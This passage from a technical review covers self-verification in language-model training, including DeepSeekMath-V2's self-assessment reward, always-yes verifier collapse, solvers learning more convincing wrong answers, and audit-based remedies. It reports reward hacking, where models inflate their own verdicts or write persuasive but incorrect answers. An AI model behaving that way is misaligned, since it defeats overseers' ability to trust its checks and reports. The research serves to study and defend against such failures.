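A verifier that scores programs one at a time from 1 to 10 has no reference point for the scale, and it tends to give high scores to any plausible program. On one problem, only 4 of 16 programs were correct but 12 received a 10, and the software submitted a program that was too slow for large inputs. A verifier that compares two programs only has to find where they differ and decide which is better. On the same problem, the comparison revealed the difference in speed, and the software chose a correct program.

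To turn comparisons into a ranking, V1 asks for a score for both programs and gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones. If programs $i$ and $j$ receive scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the comparison has weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive minimum. The overall score of a program is its weighted share of wins,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

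where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, one half for a tie and 0 for a loss. A program that wins one comparison by 9 to 4 and loses another by 6 to 7 gets 5/6, although it won only half of its comparisons.

Testing every pair of 16 programs would take 120 comparisons, but V1 uses 16 to 48. It first compares every program a minimum number of times, then mostly compares programs with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those results are the hardest to predict. With 48 comparisons per problem, this method solved 76.3% of LiveCodeBench-v6, while random pairing solved 72.5%.

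Comparing answers in pairs also works better than scoring them separately when both methods use the same number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem, counting both solutions and checks, Qwen3-4B solved about 45% of coding problems using pairs and 33% using separate scores. On 300 reported bugs in real software, a Gemini model fixed 33.3% when it compared its eight candidate repairs in pairs, 28.3% when it scored them separately and 26.3% when it submitted the first. None of these models had special training in comparison, so the gains come entirely from better selection. However, a ranking can identify the best of 16 programs without establishing that it works, and a model that must decide whether to stop or try again still needs a verdict on a single answer.

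In two comparisons, training in both roles added little to the gain from selection. Singh and colleagues applied the same tournament to the two-role model and the solving-only model. On LiveCodeBench the two-role model led by 3.6 points with the tournament and by just under three points on single attempts, so most of its lead existed before selection. The result for RISE was similar. With eight attempts and votes weighted by the model's own verdicts, the 7B model scored 49.8% and its solving-only counterpart 48.3%, a lead of 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 points on single attempts.

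PAG uses its extra computation to revise answers. Allowing a second attempt after a negative verdict raised the accuracy of its three models by 3.0, 1.6 and 2.0 points. Models that always made a second attempt, without a verdict, scored 1.2 to 1.4 points lower than PAG. This gap is a fairer estimate of the verdict's contribution than the gain from one attempt to two.

Revision can also use computation more efficiently than additional sampling. In one test, the 1.5B model checked each of eight answers and revised it once if necessary. A vote among the resulting answers beat a vote among 32 answers sampled without revision, while requiring at most 24 outputs, even counting each verdict as a separate output.

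### Self-assessment in competition proofs

The largest published application of the idea concerns mathematical proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and then used this verifier to grade the solver. The solver writes a proof followed by a critique of it, which ends in a score of its own. If the format is right, its reward is

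$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the solver's own score and $m$ rates whether the problems named in the critique are real and justify that score.

A perfect proof with an accurate critique earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the solver admits the failure and 0 if it claims success. The factor $m$ addresses a weakness of SPOC, whose verifier could earn full reward for a correct rejection that gave a false reason. DeepSeek used the same kind of rating to train the verifier itself, and the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

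Because one reward covers both the proof and the critique, the incentive to give empty answers can return. If proofs are either perfect or worthless and all critiques are sound, a solver that succeeds 5% of the time and assesses itself correctly 60% of the time earns about 0.18 on average. It would earn 0.24 by submitting an empty proof and honestly scoring it 0. As before, the incentive disappears once the solver has learned how often it fails.

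DeepSeek introduced this reward because its solver, when asked to both write and assess a proof, tended to rate the proof as correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. After training, the solver's scores helped identify its better proofs. DeepSeek had the solver work on each problem 32 times and selected the proof it scored highest. The verifier rated the selected proofs higher than the average.

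The final model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. These results required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques, and continued for up to 16 rounds of revision. DeepSeek does not report results for a model trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed.

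Later systems have mainly copied DeepSeek's search, a cycle of proving, checking and revising. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applied it to a much smaller model, with 128 initial proofs per problem. At the 2026 IMO, the Chinese company RedNote's dots-note-3.0 got a perfect score with a similar cycle. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), describes the cycle but doesn't explain how RedNote rewarded the prover and the checker in training.

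For NVIDIA's entry to the same competition, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the self-assessment reward, setting the weight of the proof to 1 and that of the critique to 0. Their system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. A reward for honest self-assessment is therefore not necessary for proofs at this level. But the system still had trained verifiers. It combined three versions of a 550B model, one of which was trained on 414,890 worked examples, more than half of them of checking. The search accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts, eight from each of two versions, were full marks. Moshkov and colleagues did not train a version with the self-assessment reward, so their result doesn't show whether it would have helped.

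Many verdicts can share the same mistake. The system's verifiers put its total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the competition also arrived at about 32 by giving too much credit on the same two problems.

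## What happens when the model's own verdict is its reward

NVIDIA's verifiers graded too generously, but this only inflated an estimate because the proofs were already finished. The same error does more damage in training if the verdict is the solver's reward, because wrong answers that the verifier accepts are then reinforced. Developers use such rewards for tasks without an answer key. If the solver and verifier share a policy, the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict that rewards it.

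### Why leniency pays

Suppose the solver is correct with probability $c$, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. The solver's average reward is then

$$R = ca + (1-c)b.$$

The imperfect verifier from earlier accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 30% of the time, the reward is 0.52. Improving the solver to 40% raises the reward by 0.04, while making the verifier accept ten percentage points more of both correct and wrong answers raises it by 0.10. In general, the reward grows with accuracy at the rate $a - b$ and with leniency at the rate 1, so an increase in leniency raises the reward at least as much as an equal increase in accuracy. Leniency is also easier to increase, since accepting more answers takes no mathematical skill.

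Leniency also removes the solver's training signal. Once the verifier accepts everything, $a - b$ is zero and all answers to a problem earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

Let $v(x,y)$ be the probability that the model, as verifier, accepts answer $y$ to problem $x$. The change of weights that most increases the average reward again has two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[v\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{solution term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla v(x,y)\big]}_{\text{verdict term}}.$$

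The solution term makes accepted answers more likely, and the verdict term makes the model more likely to accept the answers it already gives. Developers can drop the verdict term by treating each verdict as a fixed number during the update. But the solution term still reinforces any accepted answer, whether it is correct or only convincing. And because the two roles share weights, training the answers can still shift the verdicts.

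In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) measured these two effects separately in a model that generates images and judges whether they match the prompt. They dropped the verdict term throughout. A frozen copy of the original weights gave the reward in one version, and the weights being trained gave it in the other. The model's own reward rose in both versions, but its score on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen verifier and 9.4 points with the shared one.

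Chen and Pan also had the verifiers rank a fixed set of good and bad images throughout training. The frozen verifier consistently ranked the good image higher in 81% of comparisons, while the shared verifier's rate fell to 63%. Most of the lost quality therefore came from images that exploited weaknesses the verifier already had, and sharing weights added to the loss by making the verifier less accurate. The share of the loss due to each cause could differ in mathematics or programming.

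A verifier that makes mistakes does not always ruin training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, when the verifier's error rates are constant, wrong answers disappear if $a - b$ is positive, and the verifier's mistakes mainly slow learning. If $a - b$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In line with this, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that test suites did not make the faults they accepted more common when they accepted too many faulty programs but still distinguished good programs from bad ones on average.

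With verdict-based rewards, however, the error rates do not stay constant. Even if the verifier never changes, the solver can learn to make the mistakes that the verifier accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a fixed verifier accepted wrong numbers within a certain range on one side of the true answer. Its false acceptance rate rose close to 100% during training, which would not have been expected from its initial error rate.

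### Always-yes collapse

*Soft-SVeRL*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reports what happens when a model learning to follow instructions also verifies its own responses, with no safeguards. Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel", became three yes-or-no questions. The model in training then wrote responses and judged them item by item. A response earned 1 for passing every item, or partial credit for passing some. Exact rules could also check these requirements, so the researchers used them to measure real progress, but not to set the reward.

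The 7-billion-weight model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 such prompts, fell from 73.9% at the start to 55.1% by step 400. The verifier had come to say yes to almost every item, whether or not the response satisfied it, which the researchers call always-yes collapse. One cause is gradient coupling, the pull towards leniency described above. The other is that the verifier starts with the same habits as the solver, so it tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response the solver writes.

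They then added four safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each item three or eight times, and the item passes if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes. This reduces random errors but not mistakes that every vote repeats.
- **Labelled examples.** The verifier also trains on responses for which the right verdict on each item is known.
- **Replayed examples.** The verifier trains on the solver's recent responses too. An item counts as passed if at least 75% of the earlier votes were yes and as failed if at most 37.5% were, and the software discards the rest. This gives practice on current mistakes, but if the verifier confidently accepts a mistake, that mistake becomes an example of a correct response.
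- **A penalty on accepting failures.** When a response fails any item, training makes yes verdicts on that response less likely.

The combined objective is

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}},$$

where $J_{\text{gen}}$ is the average checklist reward, $J_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's accuracy on labelled and replayed examples, and $J_{\text{part}}$ is the share of yes verdicts on the failed responses. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the last two parts.

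In the published algorithm, the penalty covers every item that received a yes vote, including items the response satisfied. If a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses the word "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct verdict on the number of bullet points. This may be why a penalty weight of 0.5 gave a lower score than 0.1. The penalty also stops working in a complete collapse, because once every response passes every item, there are no failed responses left to penalise. Only the labelled examples would then still train the verifier to vote no.

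The table compares IFEval scores under different sources of reward. The researchers trained the self-verifying models for different lengths of time from the others.

| Source of the reward | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own verdicts, no safeguards** | – | – | 55.1% | – |
| **Own verdicts, all four safeguards** | 77.0% | – | – | – |
| **Verdicts of the untrained starting model** | – | 73.8% | – | – |
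| **Separate verifier, 20 billion weights** | – | 82.4% | – | 84.2% |
| **Separate verifier, 120 billion weights** | – | 84.0% | – | 85.0% |
| **Exact rules** | – | 87.2% | – | 88.9% |

The safeguarded model gained three points in 100 steps, so it might have come closer to the others with more training. It might also have collapsed later, since the run that collapsed without safeguards lasted 400 steps. Neither run had a KL penalty.

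The experiment also can't show which safeguard matters most. With labelled examples, three votes and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model scored 74.8%. Lowering the weight to 0.1 gave 75.6%, adding replayed examples 76.3%, and using eight votes 77.0%. On a test of this size, one score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the gain at each step could be due to chance. All four runs also included the labelled examples and the penalty.

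The untrained starting model caused no collapse when used as a separate verifier, but the solver also learned nothing from it in 200 steps. Its verdicts seem to have contained little that the solver could use, so much of the gain under self-verification may come from the labelled examples.

### More convincing wrong answers

Always-yes collapse is mainly a failure of the verifier. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a failure in which the answers themselves become more deceptive. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each grade-school math problem from the GSM8K dataset and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, but did not reward the verdicts. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the solver answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning turned off.

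After two rounds, the verifier accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. To find out whether the answers or the verifier had changed, Zhou showed the original verifier answers from before and after training. On a smaller sample, it accepted 65% of the old wrong answers and 89% of the new wrong answers. The new ones were shorter on average and well laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

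Models that had played no part in training also accepted the new wrong answers more often than the old ones. A Gemma model accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and a Llama model 57%, up from 48%. Training against a panel of three models, all of which had to accept an answer, still raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. When Zhou replaced the verdict with the answer key and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between accuracy and the verifier's acceptance rate did not widen.

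The solver's accuracy limits how far the verdicts can overstate it. Subtracting the accuracy $c$ from the acceptance rate $ca + (1-c)b$ gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-c)\,b - c\,(1-a) \;\leq\; 1 - c.$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The gap is largest when the verifier accepts every answer, in which case it equals the solver's error rate. Zhou's results come close to this limit when accuracy is low.

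| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4B model, no reasoning** | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| **8B model, no reasoning** | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **4B model, with reasoning** | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| **4B model, factual questions** | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The bound cannot fail, because a verifier cannot accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Only the version in the table could fail, because it uses the accuracy before training and training might lower that accuracy.

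That assumption does not always hold. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model according to the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The model's accuracy on GSM8K problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with an answer key. Some of the gain may have come from learning to put the answer in the required box, but the result is the best evidence that a model's own verdicts can be a useful reward. At 90% accuracy, the limit on the gap is only 0.10. With further training, however, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse.

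Zhou's most dramatic numbers come from a model that was not allowed to reason, so they do not describe how current models handle school mathematics. The bound suggests that the danger is in problems at the edge of a model's ability, where even a strong model is often wrong. A test with programming problems supports this. A model with 1.7 billion weights, free to reason, wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhou submitted the one that the model's own verdicts rated highest. Compared with submitting a single program, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of correct programs rose only from 27% to 29%. However, the effect was clear in only three of five training runs with a Gemma model on GSM8K.

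### Committing to an answer first

Telling the verifier to solve the problem itself before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first and to accept the solver's answer only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the verifier could see the solver's answer throughout.

A simple argument explains why. If the verifier's own answer does not depend on the solver's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently. Its false acceptance rate $b$ therefore satisfies

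$$b \leq 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is its own accuracy on those problems. In this experiment $s$ was 0.93, which puts the limit at 0.07. A rate of 0.719 is so far above it that the first verifier cannot have been working independently, whatever its instructions said.

The remedy works only if the verifier can solve the problem. Here the verifier solved 93% of problems on which the solver, with its reasoning turned off, was right about 20% of the time. In ordinary training both roles can reason, so the verifier would not have this advantage. In the programming test, having the verifier write its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a model with 8 billion weights. It raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a model with 1.7 billion weights, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

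Committing first also makes the verdict a form of agreement reward, so the model is still rewarded for a mistake it makes in both roles. The method needs answers that software can compare exactly, which rules out proofs and essays.

Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the verifier never saw the solver's answer. Across three runs, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the solver's accuracy stayed roughly flat. This is weak evidence against training with this method, because even training with the answer key added only three points in runs this short.

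### How much outside checking is enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when a rising reward hides falling accuracy and what information would reveal it. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of those are wrong, then $p(1-q)$ of all answers are correct. Suppose it first accepts 60% of answers, one third of them wrong, and later accepts 90%, two thirds of them wrong. The reward has risen by half, but correct answers have fallen from 40% to 30%. In general, accuracy falls whenever

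$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from accepting more.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, even with every answer, verdict and weight, isn't enough to determine whether the answers the verifier accepts are correct. The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one world and some wrong answers in another. Because its verdicts are the same in both worlds, training takes the same course and leaves the same record, so no program given only that record can tell the two apart. A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because it can hold the model back from correct answers as easily as from wrong ones.

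The missing information can come from audits, in which an outside source determines whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use the audits to estimate which change to the model's weights would make accepted errors more likely, and they subtract that change from the update. Before subtracting it, they remove the part that would alter the total acceptance rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

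Their theorem assumes that the audits cover every wrong answer the model might give and the verifier would accept. It also assumes that the correction keeps a minimum effectiveness $\kappa$ throughout training. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then satisfies

$$q(t) \leq e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction and $D$ is the strongest push towards errors from the verifier's reward. The first term shows the original errors dying away. The second allows some errors to remain for as long as the reward keeps pushing towards them, though doubling the strength of the correction halves this remainder in the long run. The theorem gives no fixed number of audits, because the number depends on how varied the errors are.

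In the experiment, a model with half a billion weights had to convert six digits into twelve, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a misleading hint that was right only in those two digits. Ordinary training raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% and cut accuracy from 30.5% to 2.2%. Auditing every accepted answer, about 293 per run, raised accuracy to 97.2%. Auditing one in four, 72 per run, raised it to 95.2%. A simpler correction, which did not hold acceptance steady, led to similar final accuracy (98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with one in four), so the true labels from the audits seem to have mattered more than the exact form of the correction.

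Seventy-two audits were probably enough because copying the hint was easy to recognise. A solver that makes many unrelated mistakes would need more. Other experiments used smaller shares. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their verifier the true answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable in long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Chen and Pan locked their image verifier after a short warm-up and had outside models score one image in 16, which gave better results than having them score every image.

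Which answers are checked can matter as much as how many. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites an experiment in which true labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Chen and Pan also chose deliberately: they sent out the images whose scores had risen most compared with the locked verifier's. Some random checks are still useful, because errors go unaudited in any answers that the selection rule never picks.

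### Whether the remedies restore the good equilibrium

When acceptance is the only reward, both roles earn the maximum if the solver is always correct and the verifier judges accurately. They also earn it if the verifier accepts everything, which requires no ability from either role because the solver can write anything. Neither role can gain by changing in either case, so the good equilibrium is not unique.

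Labelled examples can break this tie. Suppose half of the labelled answers are wrong, and judging them accurately adds at most $\lambda_v$ to the total reward. The good outcome then earns $1 + \lambda_v$, while accepting everything earns $1 + \lambda_v/2$. But on problems the solver cannot solve, the good outcome is unavailable, and the model could earn the most by judging the labelled examples correctly while accepting its own failed answers. A shared policy can do this if the two kinds of answer look different, much as the verifier in OpenAI's experiment may have recognised which prover had written a solution. Replayed examples train the verifier on the solver's current answers, but they cannot prevent this because the verifier supplies their labels.

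Keeping the verifier fixed only slows the decline. As Chen and Pan's model changed, the correlation between the fixed verifier's scores and those of outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When they periodically updated the verifier with its own labels for recent images, the correlation recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar pattern for language models that generate their own rewards. In one large comparison, all such rewards eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings, and remedies without outside information only delayed it.

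Repeated votes, replayed examples, penalties and frozen verifiers therefore slow the drift but do not make correct answers and checks the only stable outcome. Committing to an answer first helps more because it removes the reward for persuasion, but it leaves equilibria in which both roles make the same mistake. True labels for the solver's current answers change which outcome earns the most reward, though they require part of the answer key again.

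When the solver and verifier share a policy, those labels must be supplied throughout training. The theorem of Moya and colleagues assumes a fixed verifier, but a shared one may begin to accept new kinds of wrong answer that no earlier audit covered. The strongest evidence that a few labels can be enough in this case comes from Rentschler and Roberts, whose verifier shared all its weights with the solver. Given the true answer on 10% of prompts, their model stayed accurate through the stage of training where the same model collapsed without any true answers.
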